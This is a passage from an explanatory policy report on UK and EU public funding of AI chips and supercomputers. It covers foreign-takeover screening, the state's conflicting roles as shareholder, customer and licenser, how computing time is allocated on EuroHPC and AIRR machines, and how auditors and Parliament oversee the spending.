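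According to White & Case's *UK FDI*, the government has 30 working days for a detailed review after it "calls in" a deal, and can add another 45, or more if the buyer agrees. It can also call in a deal that nobody notified it about, up to five years after completion.

The UK government blocks or sets conditions on few of the deals it reviews under the National Security and Investment Act. Of the notifications it reviewed in the year to March 2026, it approved 95.6% without further action, and it called in 60 deals for closer review, according to the Cabinet Office's *Investment screening powers protect national security and support growth* (2026). It issued nine final orders, down from 17 the year before, and only one blocked a purchase, according to Dechert's *Insights from the Latest UK National Security and Investment Act Report* (2026). The other eight allowed the deals under conditions,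 which can include limits on transferring intellectual property, according to the law firm Katten.

These numbers include many routine deals, so they don't give the odds for a company like Tarn. Charles Russell Speechlys' *The National Security and Investment Act, Five Years On* finds that buyers from certain countries are much more likely to attract scrutiny. An American bidder for Tarn could reasonably expect approval, perhaps with a requirement to keep sensitive designs in Britain.

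The Act also applies to purchases of assets, so a bidder couldn't avoid screening by buying Tarn's designs instead of the company. For example, the Cabinet Office's *Acquisition of patent applications and associated know-how for intellectual property* (2026) contains a decision on chipmaking patents that Lace Lithography, a Norwegian company, was buying from the University of Birmingham.

Ministers can use the Act only to protect national security, so they cannot lawfully block the Tarn bid just to keep the jobs or future tax revenue in Britain. A contract with Tarn could protect those interests, which is probably the best reason to negotiate special terms along with the shares.

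It is hard to know how widely ministers will interpret national security. In *Under Burnham, Investment Screening Remains Hard to Predict*, a commentary for the London defence think tank RUSI, Dan Spacie describes a conflict under the Starmer government between protecting strategic assets and attracting foreign money. He thinks it is still uncertain which capabilities the Burnham government will decide Britain must control.

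Under a 2019 EU regulation, the Commission and other member states can comment on a foreign purchase, but the country where the company is based makes the final decision on whether to allow it. In December 2025, EU negotiators agreed on a revision that would require every member state to screen purchases in certain fields, including AI and semiconductors.

Spain would therefore decide on a foreign bid for Openchip, in which it has invested €115.8 million. If a bidder offered twice what Spain paid per share, it would make a profit of about €116 million by approving the sale. France's position with Bull is simpler because France owns the whole company and can refuse to sell.

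Governments also have tools that were not designed for takeovers but can affect them. The table applies them to the Tarn bid.

| Tool | How it could help | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Export licences | Restrict the transfer of controlled designs to the buyer's country | Don't stop the change of owner |
| Purchase contracts | Require continued supply and support, or allow cancellation if the owner changes | Depend on what the contract provides |
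| Competition law | Block a merger that would leave customers with too little choice | Doesn't protect British ownership as such |
| Sector regulation | Set security rules for Tarn's products under any owner | The UK has no dedicated regulator for AI chips |

The British state owned no part of Arm when Nvidia tried to buy the company from SoftBank for $40 billion, but the government could still order a national security review, which it did in 2021. Competition authorities in the UK, the EU and the US also had objections, and Nvidia gave up in February 2022. It is hard to see what a 0.2% stake would have added.

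Contracts are useful only if the penalty for breaking them is large enough. *Establish Public Benefit Conditions on All Federal Investment in AI*, from the American research group AI Now Institute, recommends that companies that repeatedly break public-benefit conditions repay the money with interest and lose future support. The institute also wants the government to check compliance itself instead of trusting companies' statements. It notes that many conditions attached to American chip subsidies were not legally binding.

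But repayment might not deter the buyer of Tarn. If Tarn had a £49 million government order, about the average for the three British chip contracts, repaying it all would add only 0.6% to the cost of an £8 billion takeover. A veto, or a court order to keep certain work in Britain, would be stronger protection.

### Does public ownership help or weaken oversight?

Supporters of public shareholdings argue that a state that owns shares may hear about a shortage of cash, a new overseas factory or a possible sale months before it becomes public. The state can then raise security concerns while the company is still making its plans. Officials who screen takeovers may not see a deal until the owners have agreed a price.

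This argument depends on the investment agreement. A government with a board seat at Tarn would probably know about the bid before anyone outside the company, but one with a 0.2% stake and no information rights might learn about it from the newspapers. Screening officials can also legally require information from the companies involved, so a board seat mainly gives the government information earlier and more regularly.

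Another argument is that the public should share in the profits from AI. IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026) describes a bill in the US Congress that would require certain AI companies to transfer 50% of their shares to a public wealth fund, and cites a congressional report that warns of constitutional challenges. Under British company law, exactly half of the votes would be enough to block any resolution but not to pass one. At Tarn, by contrast, the state would make a profit of £6 million on the sale, too little to change public finances or the company's behaviour.

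Critics worry that a government with shares in a company will regulate it less strictly. The American Action Forum's *AI Brought to You by the Feds* argues that the proposed public stakes would entangle the US government with AI companies. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may be interested in such a deal partly as insurance against regulation.

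The US Commerce Department negotiated the government's stake in Intel and also decides which chips American companies may export, so its decisions can affect the value of the government's own shares. The stake is large enough for this to matter. Its value had risen almost sixfold by mid-2026, according to the blog post *Wind of change* by betterthanrandom. That would turn $8.9 billion into roughly $50 billion.

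Officials may learn more about a company when the state owns shares in it, but the shareholding can also lead the state to tell Parliament and the public less. As an investor, the state has good reasons to protect the company's confidential plans. The Sovereign AI Fund already withholds the size of its investments for commercial reasons.

Ministers may also find it hard to let the company fail. The £10 million at stake in Tarn would not justify a rescue, but ministers who had publicly called the company a national success might want to avoid the embarrassment. The pressure would be much greater if a public supercomputer were waiting for Tarn's chips.

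### The British state's roles at Fractile and OLIX

The British state is a shareholder and customer of both Fractile and OLIX, and it also decides on any export licences they need. The UK government says in its hardware plan that the Export Control Joint Unit, which handles licence applications, is working with chip designers so that licences suit companies' needs while meeting security obligations. The plan lists this among its investment measures, next to the Sovereign AI Fund. Clear licensing advice is useful to a start-up and needn't mean lenient decisions, but the government is asking licensing officials to help the companies grow.

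Some of the conflicts arise within a single department. The Cabinet Office runs investment screening and has announced the fund's recent investments. If it now controls the fund, as seems likely, it would both own shares in Fractile and decide whether a foreign company could buy Fractile. The business department announced the chip contracts, and its predecessor included the export unit, so the department may both buy the chips and license exports.

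The state's financial interest in these decisions is too small for any sensible government to compromise national security over it. If the fund owns 0.2% of Fractile and refusing an export licence would reduce the company's value by £500 million, the state's shares would lose £1 million. At OLIX, where a £10 million investment would have bought at most about 1.3%, a £100 million fall in value would cost the state no more than £1.3 million.

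The purchase contracts create a stronger conflict, because the state might not get its chips if Fractile or OLIX lost an important export customer and ran short of money. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade has also promised that its support for the chip industry will create more than 450 jobs, and refusing an export licence could undermine that promise.

The state's roles would favour different responses to a foreign bid for Fractile. As a shareholder, the state would profit from approving the bid. As a customer, it might welcome a rich new owner that could guarantee delivery, or fear that the owner would abandon a small British order. The policy of building domestic companies would favour keeping Fractile independent, while the screening law would allow ministers to consider only national security.

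Selling the shares would remove only the smallest of these conflicts. It would help more to have officials with no responsibility for the fund or the chip contracts advise on screening and licences, and to publish their reasons where security allows. Under the screening law, the government must disclose when it has made a final order but doesn't have to publish anything about individual deals before then, according to *Notices of final orders under the National Security and Investment Act 2021* (2022). If it unconditionally approved the sale of a company it part-owned, the public might never see the reasoning.

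### Evidence from other industries

There is some evidence that governments are lenient towards organisations they own. In *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016), David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro compared public and private organisations under two American environmental laws. They used records for more than 3,000 power plants and 1,000 hospitals from 2000 to 2011, and for about 4,200 water utilities in a later period.

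Public power plants and hospitals were 9% more likely than private ones to break the Clean Air Act, and 20% less likely to be fined when they did. Public water utilities also had 14% more health violations under the drinking water law. Konisky and Teodoro argue that public bodies find it harder to raise money for compliance, and that regulators find it politically harder to punish them.

This study is only a rough guide to Fractile or OLIX. Its public organisations were wholly owned by governments, often local ones, and provided essential services that a regulator couldn't easily close. A 0.2% stake would presumably have a much weaker effect, if any. Ownership also wasn't randomly assigned, so other differences between the public and private organisations may explain part of the result.

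Research on company debt is closer to the case of a partial stake. *Government Ownership and the Cost of Debt* (2015), by Ginka Borisova and colleagues, examined the bonds of listed companies in 43 countries from 1991 to 2010. Companies with state shareholders generally paid more to borrow, and the researchers attribute this to governments' influence on investment decisions. During financial crises, however, state ownership was associated with lower borrowing costs. Lenders seem to have expected governments to rescue companies they partly owned, though this doesn't show how often governments did.

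### What a chip designer knows about AI training

Even a well-informed shareholder in a chip designer would learn little about how customers train AI models. The designer normally knows who bought its chips, how many they bought and how fast the chips are, so it can estimate how much computing power each customer has gained. But it can't tell from the sale whether the customer will train a new model or run an existing one.

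Customers may reveal more when they ask for technical help. An engineer who fixes a software problem might learn a model's size or how many chips it uses. But those details usually belong to the customer, and the designer has often agreed to keep them secret. A shareholder's information rights would rarely cover them.

If the designer also runs the chips as a cloud service, it can see which customers use them, when, and how many chips each job occupies. It still can't easily tell what data a customer is using or what the resulting model can do. A government shareholder would need a specific right to the usage records, and the company would need its customers' permission or a legal duty to share the records.

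Fractile and OLIX are particularly poor sources of information about training because they design chips for inference. Their sales could indicate who is running large AI services, but companies would probably still train most of their models on other chips. The state may learn more by using the chips itself. Fractile's founder, Walter Goodwin, says the AI Security Institute will be among the public bodies with access to the new hardware through the AIRR. The institute could then study how the chips behave when running advanced models, whether or not the state still owns shares in Fractile.

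## Who gets to use publicly funded computing time?

Researchers, public bodies and small companies can get free time on public AI supercomputers in the EU and the UK. Applicants usually get small awards in days or weeks, but must compete for large ones. The UK government also sets capacity aside for the AI Security Institute and for start-ups that the Sovereign AI Fund selects.

Both systems measure awards in GPU hours. A GPU hour is one GPU used for one hour, so a job that occupies 100 GPUs for ten hours uses 1,000 GPU hours.

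### EuroHPC machines and AI factories

The EuroHPC JU gives out only the EU's share of each machine's time, and host countries allocate the rest.

Companies can apply to the AI factories at any time through three routes. A fourth route is for AI research and EU-funded projects. The award sizes and decision times below come from *Access to the EuroHPCJU supercomputers* (2025), a presentation by IT4I, the Czech national supercomputing centre.

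| Route | Intended users | Award | Time to use it | Target decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | Newcomers and small firms | 5,000 GPU hours | Up to 3 months | 2 working days |
| Fast Lane | Small firms that know supercomputers | 10,000–50,000 GPU hours | Up to 3 months | 4 working days |
| Large Scale | Firms with large AI projects | 50,000–2.4 million GPU hours | Up to 12 months | 2 weeks after the cut-off date |
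| AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects | Researchers, public bodies and firms | 20,000–90,000 node hours | 6 months | 1 month after the cut-off date |

A node is one server in the machine. The big EuroHPC machines mostly have four GPUs in each AI node, so the research awards come to roughly 80,000 to 360,000 GPU hours.

According to the EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access*, staff take applications for the smallest awards in order of arrival and check only whether the applicant is eligible and the job is technically feasible. They can decide in two days because they don't have to rank the projects. But a weak project can use up time that a better one would have needed a week later. Large Scale applications go through a proper evaluation, with two cut-off dates a month.

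The older routes for scientific computing are much slower. Peer review for Extreme Scale access, the route for the largest projects, takes six months, according to slides from the EU Publications Office.

The JU limits the time companies can get through the industrial routes to 30% of the EU's share, according to ADR Association (2025), an industry body for AI, data and robotics. On JUPITER, where the EU's half is equivalent to about 12,000 chips, that would be about 3,600 chips running continuously. Winners of certain European Innovation Council awards skip the evaluation and go to the front of the queue, so the EU's choice of start-ups to fund also affects who gets computing time.

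Users must acknowledge the JU's machines in any related publications, help with events that publicise the work and submit a final report, according to the EuroHPC JU's *FAQs*. These general conditions don't require a company to publish its results or release its model, though individual calls can add conditions.

### The EU's share of a gigafactory

The gigafactories will have separate rules for the time that the EU buys. The JU's Governing Board sets the detailed conditions, but the Council of the European Union's 2026 regulation requires it to give free access to

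- public bodies, which include most public universities,
- companies of any size, for research and innovation that certain EU programmes fund or have recognised with a quality label, and
- small companies and scale-ups, for their own innovation projects.

A large car maker without EU research funding therefore has no right to free computing time to train a model for its own products. A start-up can use free computing time to develop a chatbot, but Article 12b doesn't specify when running that chatbot for paying customers stops being innovation.

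The board must also reserve some capacity for EU-funded research projects and give them priority in the schedule. The regulation doesn't set a percentage. The board can write special rules for projects that matter to the EU's strategy or security.

If one type of user gets far too little time compared with demand, the board has to correct the imbalance. The paragraph on this refers back to a list that sorts users by where they are based, so it could mean that the board should balance countries, though the more natural reading is that it should balance universities against companies.

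The EU may also give free computing time to European projects that develop open frontier models, meaning very advanced AI models that others can use. The JU would choose the projects through an EU-wide competition, and the winners would have to make their models widely available to public authorities, scientists and businesses. The paragraph doesn't make clear whether they must also release their training data.

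One such project could use up most of what the EU buys. At the hypothetical €2 per chip-hour used earlier, the EU would get 20 million chip-hours a year in the first phase of a large gigafactory. Meta used about 31 million H100 hours to train the largest of its Llama 3.1 models in 2024. A project of that size would use the EU's entire share for about a year and a half, leaving nothing for small firms or reserved research.

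The EU could spread the work across its seven gigafactories, since at the same price the €1 billion it has for all of them would buy 100 million chip-hours a year. Member states can also donate some of their own computing time to these projects. But a large training run works best on one machine, so the board will probably have to choose between giving time to a few big models and giving it to many smaller users.

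### Applying for time on the AIRR

The AIRR has two routes that are always open, both for small awards on Isambard-AI or Zenith. UKRI removed Dawn from these routes in October 2026.

| Route | Who can apply | GPU hours per project | Time to use them | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | UK researchers in universities, companies and other organisations | 10,000 | 3 months | Open |
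| Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized UK companies | 20,000 | 3 months | Open |
| AI open access call | UK researchers and AI developers | 50,000–1.4 million | 6 or 12 months | Closed in July 2026 |
| Sovereign AI's computing offer | Start-ups with substantial AI research in the UK | Up to 1 million | Not specified | Latest round closed |

A Gateway award can keep about five chips running for three months. UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* estimates that successful applicants wait a month. Officials from UKRI and the business department sort applications into three tiers and give computing time to the top tier first. If there isn't enough, they choose partly at random, with priority for people who haven't used the AIRR before. Through Rapid Access, UKRI aims to get small firms onto a machine within two weeks, according to a companion page.

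Companies have to put some of their own money into a project, because free computing time counts as a subsidy. For a small firm doing industrial research, the computing time can make up at most 70% of the project's cost. If the time is worth £35,000, the whole project must cost at least £50,000, and the firm must pay the other £15,000 for things like staff and software. The limit falls to 45% for experimental development, which is closer to a finished product, so the firm would need about £43,000 of its own for the same amount of computing time.

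Large awards come from occasional calls. The *AI open access call* offered up to 8 million GPU hours on Isambard-AI, about a sixth of what the machine can provide in a year. That would be enough for 160 of the smallest projects or five of the largest.

UKRI had applicants review up to five of each other's proposals and automatically rejected anyone who failed to return their reviews. To stop applicants from marking down their competitors, it assigned them proposals whose scores couldn't affect their own ranking. Good proposals near the cut-off could go into a partial lottery, and officials made the final decision.

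This method doesn't need outside reviewers, who are hard to find in a fast-moving field. Companies have more reason to dislike it, since a reviewer might work for a rival and learn something useful from the proposal even without influencing the result. A lottery is also reasonable when two projects' scores are too close to separate them.

### Time set aside for government priorities

The Starmer government decided in 2025 to concentrate AIRR time on ambitious projects instead of spreading it thinly. Its priorities included medical research, new materials, nuclear fusion, engineering biology and quantum technology. The first call under this policy offered awards of 200,000 to 1 million GPU hours, according to the *AIRR compute opportunity* guidance.

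It also guaranteed dedicated capacity for the AI Security Institute and Sovereign AI, without specifying how many GPU hours. Both decide how to use their capacity, so they don't have to compete with universities in each call. *UK Sovereign AI* (Hazell, 2026) reports that the institute has used Isambard-AI with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute to study data poisoning, in which someone corrupts a model's training data.

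UKRI and the business department can pause projects from the open access call to make room for urgent national needs. They promise to give affected users as much notice as possible and to help them reschedule.

Sovereign AI judges start-ups on their importance to the UK, technical quality, growth plans and need for large amounts of computing power. The first six winners included Prima Mente, which studies brain diseases, and Cosine, which builds coding models for defence and other regulated industries.

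In April 2026, a member of the House of Lords asked whether a start-up could get computing time without a check that it had followed copyright law when training its models. In a written answer on Parallel Parliament, Baroness Lloyd replied that the fund expected companies to obey the law. Sovereign AI says companies using the AIRR undergo due diligence, but neither statement describes a specific check of their training data.

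### What a million GPU hours can do

A start-up awarded 1 million GPU hours could use 1,000 chips for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. If it had all of Isambard-AI to itself, it would use up the award in under eight days. On xAI's Colossus, which had 200,000 chips in March 2025, the same number of GPU hours would take five hours.

A start-up could still use the award to train a fairly small language model from scratch or adapt a much larger existing one, since Meta used about 1.5 million H100 hours to train the smallest Llama 3.1 model. But the start-up couldn't compete with the leading companies on model size.

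### Demand and use

Demand from start-ups is much higher than the AIRR can meet. In three months, Sovereign AI received over 200 applications for more than 67 million GPU hours, according to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). Isambard-AI can provide at most 47.7 million GPU hours a year:

5,448 chips × 8,760 hours ≈ 47.7 million GPU hours

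The start-ups had therefore asked for the equivalent of the whole machine for about 17 months. Some would surely have asked for less if they had had to pay. But the average request was about 335,000 GPU hours, a third of the maximum, which means that many applicants weren't asking for as much as they could get.

The first six start-ups received over 3 million GPU hours between them, according to Underside's *UK Sovereign AI Fund* (2026), a blog post about the official announcement. That averages about half a million each. In June, Sovereign AI doubled the time available to start-ups but didn't give the new total.

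AI minister Kanishka Narayan said in January 2026 that Isambard-AI as a whole had more than 350 active projects, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The number of projects is a poor measure of how busy the machine is, since 350 projects would use 7% of its capacity at 10,000 GPU hours each per year and 73% at 100,000.

Salmon (2026) reports in *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* that the business department has since published a first evaluation of the AIRR, carried out by the consultancy London Economics. The evaluation covers how the government set up the machines and how they operated early on.

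In the EU, each gigafactory's host will have to send the JU's Governing Board an audit report and data on the use of the EU's computing time by 31 January every year. Article 12b doesn't require the board to publish the data.

The decision times in the EU and the UK are targets, and disputes between funders can add months, as they reportedly did for German companies on JUPITER.

### Free time for start-ups that may be sold abroad

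A start-up could use a public supercomputer to train a valuable model and then sell itself to an American company, and the computing award would earn the state nothing from the sale. At a hypothetical £2 per GPU hour, an award of 1 million hours is worth £2 million. If the government had instead spent that money on shares in a start-up worth £50 million, it would own 4%. If the company issued no more shares and later sold for £500 million, the government would receive £20 million.

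The UK government has a right of first refusal on investments in some of the recipients. It says this lets the public benefit from the awards, but the government would still have to pay for the shares. Its better argument is that free computing time helps promising companies do their research in Britain, where they train staff and work with universities. Prima Mente, for example, collaborates with Oxford, Imperial and Edinburgh.

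Odyssey shows that this support is hard to tie to one country. British researchers founded the company, which builds AI models that simulate the world. It has a research team in the UK and operations in California, so it could do the work for its award in Britain and earn most of the resulting income in America.

The government could require a company to repay the value of its computing time if it moves abroad within a few years. That wouldn't stop a large takeover, but it would recover the public's money.

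The EU has a similar problem because its regulation gives small companies free gigafactory time for innovation, but the access rules in Article 12b don't require them to stay in Europe afterwards.

### Reserving time for European and British users

AIRR projects must take place in the UK and aim to benefit it, according to *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*. A researcher in Paris therefore couldn't lead one. The EU is more open, and will make its share of gigafactory time available to users in countries associated with Horizon Europe, including the UK.

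Taxpayers can reasonably expect priority on machines they paid for, especially when there isn't enough computing time for everyone. Hazell, who works for the centre that runs Isambard-AI, also argues on security grounds that countries renting AI from abroad leave someone else holding the "off switch". In June 2026, for example, British companies lost tools they had started to build on when the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models.

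However, those companies lost a model, and time on Isambard-AI replaces it only if somebody uses that time to train a comparable one. Cosine is trying to do this with Lumen Sovereign, a coding model planned for late 2026.

Restricting access by location can also exclude good collaborators without keeping the benefits at home. The EU's test for gigafactory users is where they are based, so a start-up in Berlin can pass even if American investors own most of it.

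Another drawback of reserving capacity is that chips stand idle when the users with priority don't need them. The operator can reduce this waste by running other people's jobs in the gaps and interrupting them when the priority users need the chips. That suits programs that regularly save their progress, but not a service that has to respond at any time.

### Research and commercial use

The government originally funded Isambard-AI mainly for public research. The grant's project description, the University of Bristol's *Schedule 4*, lists AI safety research and research by universities, non-profit organisations and public bodies. It doesn't name companies among the intended users, although its definition of research includes experimental development, which companies also do.

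Since then, start-ups have become a much bigger part of the plan. The first six companies to win time from Sovereign AI got over 3 million GPU hours, more than a third of what researchers and companies across the country competed for in the open access call. Hours given to start-ups are unavailable to university researchers, who are less able to raise private money for cloud computing.

Free computing time can also distort competition between companies. Hazell reports that Doubleword, one of the six, runs AI models on Isambard-AI for 90–95% less than other leading providers charge. He doesn't say whether that figure includes the cost of the hardware, which Doubleword uses for free. If it doesn't, the comparison is unfair to rivals that have to rent their chips.

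The case for admitting companies is that research has little economic effect until somebody turns it into a product, and start-ups often can't afford to test their ideas at scale. Rapid Access is only for development before a product goes on sale, which leaves ordinary commercial operation to the market. The EU's 30% cap on industrial use gives universities more certainty, but it could leave good company projects waiting while research time goes unused.

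## Who checks how the money is spent?

Public auditors can check the purchase of a supercomputer fairly easily, because they can inspect the contract, the price and the machine. They see much less when the money goes to a consortium that sells computing time, or to a start-up in return for shares.

### The EuroHPC board and its votes

The EuroHPC JU's Governing Board is the first check on its spending. It adopts the yearly work programme and chooses the winning gigafactory consortia. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories/AI Gigafactories* (2026) lists the board's members as the Commission, 37 Participating States and three private members. Under the 2026 regulation from the Council of the European Union, the private members cannot vote on gigafactories.

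For most gigafactory decisions, the Commission has half of the votes and the Participating States in the EU have the other half. A decision needs the support of the Commission and of at least 55% of those states, representing at least 65% of their combined population. If all 27 EU countries take part, at least 15 must agree. Germany, France and Italy have nearly half of the EU's population, so together they could block a decision that everyone else supported.

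A different rule applies to decisions about a gigafactory's public governance body, the group of funders whose approval the consortium needs for a sale. Each country's votes depend on how much it has committed to that gigafactory, and a decision needs 75% of all votes, including those of absent members. Suppose one country commits €120 million and another €80 million. If the Commission again has half of the votes, the two countries have 30% and 20%. The Commission and the first country can decide together with 80%, but the Commission and the second have only 70%. Countries keep these votes until the contract for computing time expires.

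The board's members have a stake in the programme. Many of the countries on the board host EuroHPC machines, and France owns Bull, which builds some of them. Members have good reasons to watch each other, but less reason to question whether the whole programme is worth its cost.

### The European Parliament's limited role

The Council, which represents the member states' governments, only had to consult Parliament before adopting the gigafactory regulation. For most EU laws, Parliament can block a proposal or insist on changes.

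Parliament gave its opinion on 17 December 2025, a month before the Council adopted the regulation. According to the European Parliament's *European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC)* (2025), Parliament wanted the board to monitor and regularly report how much of each gigafactory's capacity was in use. It also asked for a yearly report on the number of new large AI models, the share of capacity used to develop European ones, and energy and water efficiency. The final regulation contains none of these duties.

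Parliament can also check the spending afterwards, when it decides whether to grant "discharge", its formal approval of how an EU body carried out a past budget. Refusing discharge would embarrass the JU, but it wouldn't undo a purchase. The European Parliament's *Discharge 2024* (2026) contains the decisions on the joint undertakings' 2024 budgets, which Parliament took on 29 April 2026, 16 months after that budget year ended. By then the JU had chosen all 19 AI factories.

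### The yearly audit report from each gigafactory

Under Article 12b(17)(l) of the regulation, each host's audit report and data on the EU's computing time are due by 31 January and cover the previous financial year. If a gigafactory opens in late 2028, its first report will probably be due in January 2029 and cover only a few months.

The requirement doesn't specify who carries out the audit, or whether the report must cover anything beyond the EU's computing time, such as sales to commercial customers. The consortium chooses the host, so the host may be reporting on its own partners. Each country that funds a gigafactory also agrees separate reporting and audit requirements with the JU, which could make it hard to add up all the public use of one machine.

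The hosting agreement must give the EU "effective and proportionate scrutiny and control" to protect its strategic interests. If a supplier of computing equipment belongs to the consortium, the agreement must include stronger safeguards against conflicts of interest. The Commission's 2025 proposal, reproduced by EU Monitor, provides for audits and on-the-spot checks by the Commission, the European Court of Auditors and OLAF, the EU's anti-fraud office.

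### What the EU's auditors found

The European Court of Auditors checks every year whether the JU's accounts are reliable and its revenue and payments are lawful. It approved all three for 2024 in a report published on 31 October 2025, according to ERA Portal Austria's *ECA report gives green light to Joint Undertakings* (2025).

As part of this work, the auditors traced five research payments to the organisations that received the money in the end. They found weak control of staff time records in one project and wrongly calculated staff costs in another. Five payments is a small sample, but the JU also reported an error rate, based on the Commission's audits, of only 0.84% for an older research programme.

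The auditors were more critical of the JU's slow progress. By the end of 2024, the EU and the Participating States had contributed only 17% of their target for the 2021–2027 programmes. The states alone had reached 5%, not counting money they paid directly to contractors. The JU's surplus cash had grown from €840.7 million to €904.7 million in a year. It had also failed to fill 14 of 39 new posts, which left it with 40 staff to manage programmes worth about €7 billion.

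The new AI factories caused some of the delay, because the JU cancelled or postponed other investments to make room for them. It awarded about €765 million to the first seven hosts in December 2024.

The auditors also highlighted advance payments to an unnamed supplier whose finances had become a concern. The JU estimated that it could lose up to €88.4 million. The gigafactory contracts should avoid this kind of loss, because the public buyers pay only once the machine works.

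The JU said it had paid some older research grants late because it was behind in checking the recipients' reports. It had also dealt with some earlier criticisms, for instance by testing its emergency plans. But the auditors still considered the staffing and cash problems unresolved.

The auditors' approval means that the JU kept proper accounts and spent the money legally. It doesn't show that JUPITER was worth €500 million or that its users do good research with it.

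The Court of Auditors examined results in its 2025 report on the EU's chip strategy. The EU aimed for 20% of the value of world chip production by 2030, but the Commission's own forecast was 11.7%. The auditors found reasonable progress in carrying out the strategy, but they thought the Chips Act was "very unlikely to be sufficient" to reach the target and asked for an urgent "reality check".

In a six-page reply to the auditors' 77-page report, the Commission ruled out revising the strategy before June 2026, according to Delano's *Microprocessors everywhere, Europe nowhere*. The Commission kept to that timetable, proposing a new Chips Act on 3 June 2026.

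Money from the EU's pandemic recovery fund, which countries could spend on EuroHPC machines and Spain used for Openchip, is harder to trace. The fund's payments to countries don't depend on what their projects actually cost. The European Court of Auditors' *EU's multi-billion COVID fund not transparent enough* (2026) criticised the lack of public information on recipients, actual costs and results.

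### Who answers to the UK Parliament

In the UK, ministers answer to Parliament for their policies, while each department's accounting officer is personally responsible for how it spends its money. The accounting officer is normally the permanent secretary, the department's most senior civil servant. An accounting officer who thinks a project is poor value for money can ask the minister for a written order before going ahead. The government normally publishes such orders, so ministers have a reason to avoid them.

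The National Audit Office (NAO) audits departments' accounts and investigates whether they get value for money. It is independent of the government and works for Parliament. It can't legally question the merits of a policy, so it could examine how well the government bought British AI chips, but not whether supporting British chips was a good aim. The Public Accounts Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, questions officials about the NAO's findings.

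The break-up of DSIT in July 2026 has made it less clear who is responsible for the AIRR and the Sovereign AI Fund. MPs may have to establish which department is now in charge of each before they can question an accounting officer about it.

### The NAO's findings on supercomputers

The National Audit Office's *DSIT’s investment in research infrastructure* (2026) examines how well DSIT and UKRI developed and ran research facilities. The NAO carried out six case studies and reviewed business cases, the documents that justify a project before it gets funding.

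It found that DSIT and UKRI had been too slow to replace ageing supercomputers and had lacked an overall computing strategy until recently. ARCHER2 in Edinburgh was due to close 13 months before its replacement could start, though UKRI believed it could limit the effects on researchers. The replacement's £750 million cost includes five years of operation and a reserve for unexpected expenses.

The NAO also found that some early business cases seriously underestimated how difficult the projects would be. UKRI spent £46 million of a £49 million budget upgrading an aircraft and then decided to retire it. The AIRR's mixed-chip supercomputer could face similar problems because it depends on chips that are still in development. However, 58% of the projects in UKRI's main infrastructure fund reported no major threat to their goals.

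At a Public Accounts Committee hearing on 11 June (*Investment in research infrastructure*, 2026), UKRI's chief executive, Ian Chapman, accepted that UKRI had not monitored its facilities consistently and said it was moving towards a single approach. But he rejected the NAO's finding that UKRI didn't manage all its facilities as one portfolio.

Emran Mian, then DSIT's permanent secretary, told the committee that the department would once have bought the fastest chips for the AIRR, probably from one or two American companies, but now wanted to give British firms a chance. The chair called this "a very welcome answer indeed". Nobody asked at that point what the government would do if the British chips were late or slow, and the next question was about university finances.

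### Questions to ministers and freedom of information

Members of both Houses can question ministers directly, but they don't always get a full answer. On 1 June 2026, Baroness Kidron asked whether the Sovereign AI Fund would refuse to support companies that trained AI abroad on copyrighted work without a licence. According to the record on Parallel Parliament, Baroness Lloyd replied that companies must follow applicable UK law, but she did not answer the question about training abroad.

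Under the Freedom of Information Act, anyone can ask a public body for information it holds. The body can refuse if disclosure would harm someone's commercial interests, but only when the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in disclosure. The Information Commissioner can overrule a refusal. The New Contract used the Act to investigate the conditions on the Sovereign AI Fund's investments.

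The Act covers universities and companies that the government wholly owns. It should therefore cover the University of Bristol and BTI, the company that holds the fund's shares, but it does not cover Fractile or HPE. The EU has similar rules for documents that the JU holds. Those rules do not cover a consortium's internal papers unless the JU has copies.

### A potential conflict of interest at the Sovereign AI Fund

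Suzanne Ashman, the fund's managing partner, previously worked for an investment firm that had funded two companies in the fund's portfolio. The government says she takes no part in decisions that involve a real or perceived conflict with her personal or financial interests. No one has alleged wrongdoing.

In answer to a parliamentary question in May 2026, AI minister Kanishka Narayan said that more than 60 people had applied for Suzanne Ashman's post in a five-stage competition and that ministers had no say in the result, according to Parallel Parliament. Sovereign AI's *Conflicts of Interest Declaration and Appointment Process of Suzanne Ashman* (2026) adds that civil servants and outside experts interviewed the candidates. The permanent secretary agreed to the safeguards.

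A state venture fund that hires experienced investors can hardly avoid such conflicts, because those investors will often have worked for firms that backed the same start-ups. The general risk is that public money raises the value of shares that a former employer still owns.

The usual solution is to keep the person out of the decision. This may work less well for the head of an organisation, because the colleagues who decide instead may report to that person. BTI's board could avoid this problem by making those decisions itself. To check the safeguards, outsiders would need to know which companies are affected and who made the decisions about them, and Narayan's answer doesn't include either.

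### When the money passes through another organisation

Public money often goes through a university, a company or a joint body before anyone spends it on chips. Each step can separate the people accountable for the money from those who know how it was spent.

More than 80% of UKRI's funding goes to universities, and Chapman told MPs that it wasn't his job to "micromanage" them and that he wanted to judge them by their results. This approach protects their independence, but it means the NAO can examine UKRI's grant for Isambard-AI much more easily than the University of Bristol's daily decisions about the machine.

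Spending by a joint body is difficult to oversee because different auditors check different parts of it. The European Court of Auditors checks the EU's half of the spending on JUPITER, while German federal and state auditors are responsible for the German half. Nobody has to judge whether the €500 million as a whole was well spent.

A gigafactory consortium mostly spends private money, so public auditors have no general reason to inspect all its accounts. But they can check whether public buyers received the computing time they paid for, which is probably the most important question under an off-take contract.

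The gap in oversight is largest when the state buys new shares in a start-up. The money then belongs to the company, which can spend it on engineers, rent or a chip design that may fail. Ministers still have to answer to Parliament for the fund. According to Parallel Parliament, BTI's board reviews the fund's performance, but it also gave the fund's investment committee its powers.

### What the public can find out

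| | Bought machine | Off-take contract | Equity stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Isambard-AI and JUPITER | EU gigafactories | Sovereign AI Fund |
| Price | Published contract values | Published maximum, with hourly prices still to come from bidders | Withheld |
| What the public gets | Published number of chips and, for JUPITER, share of time | Depends on the hourly price | Stake withheld by the fund, but company filings should show it |
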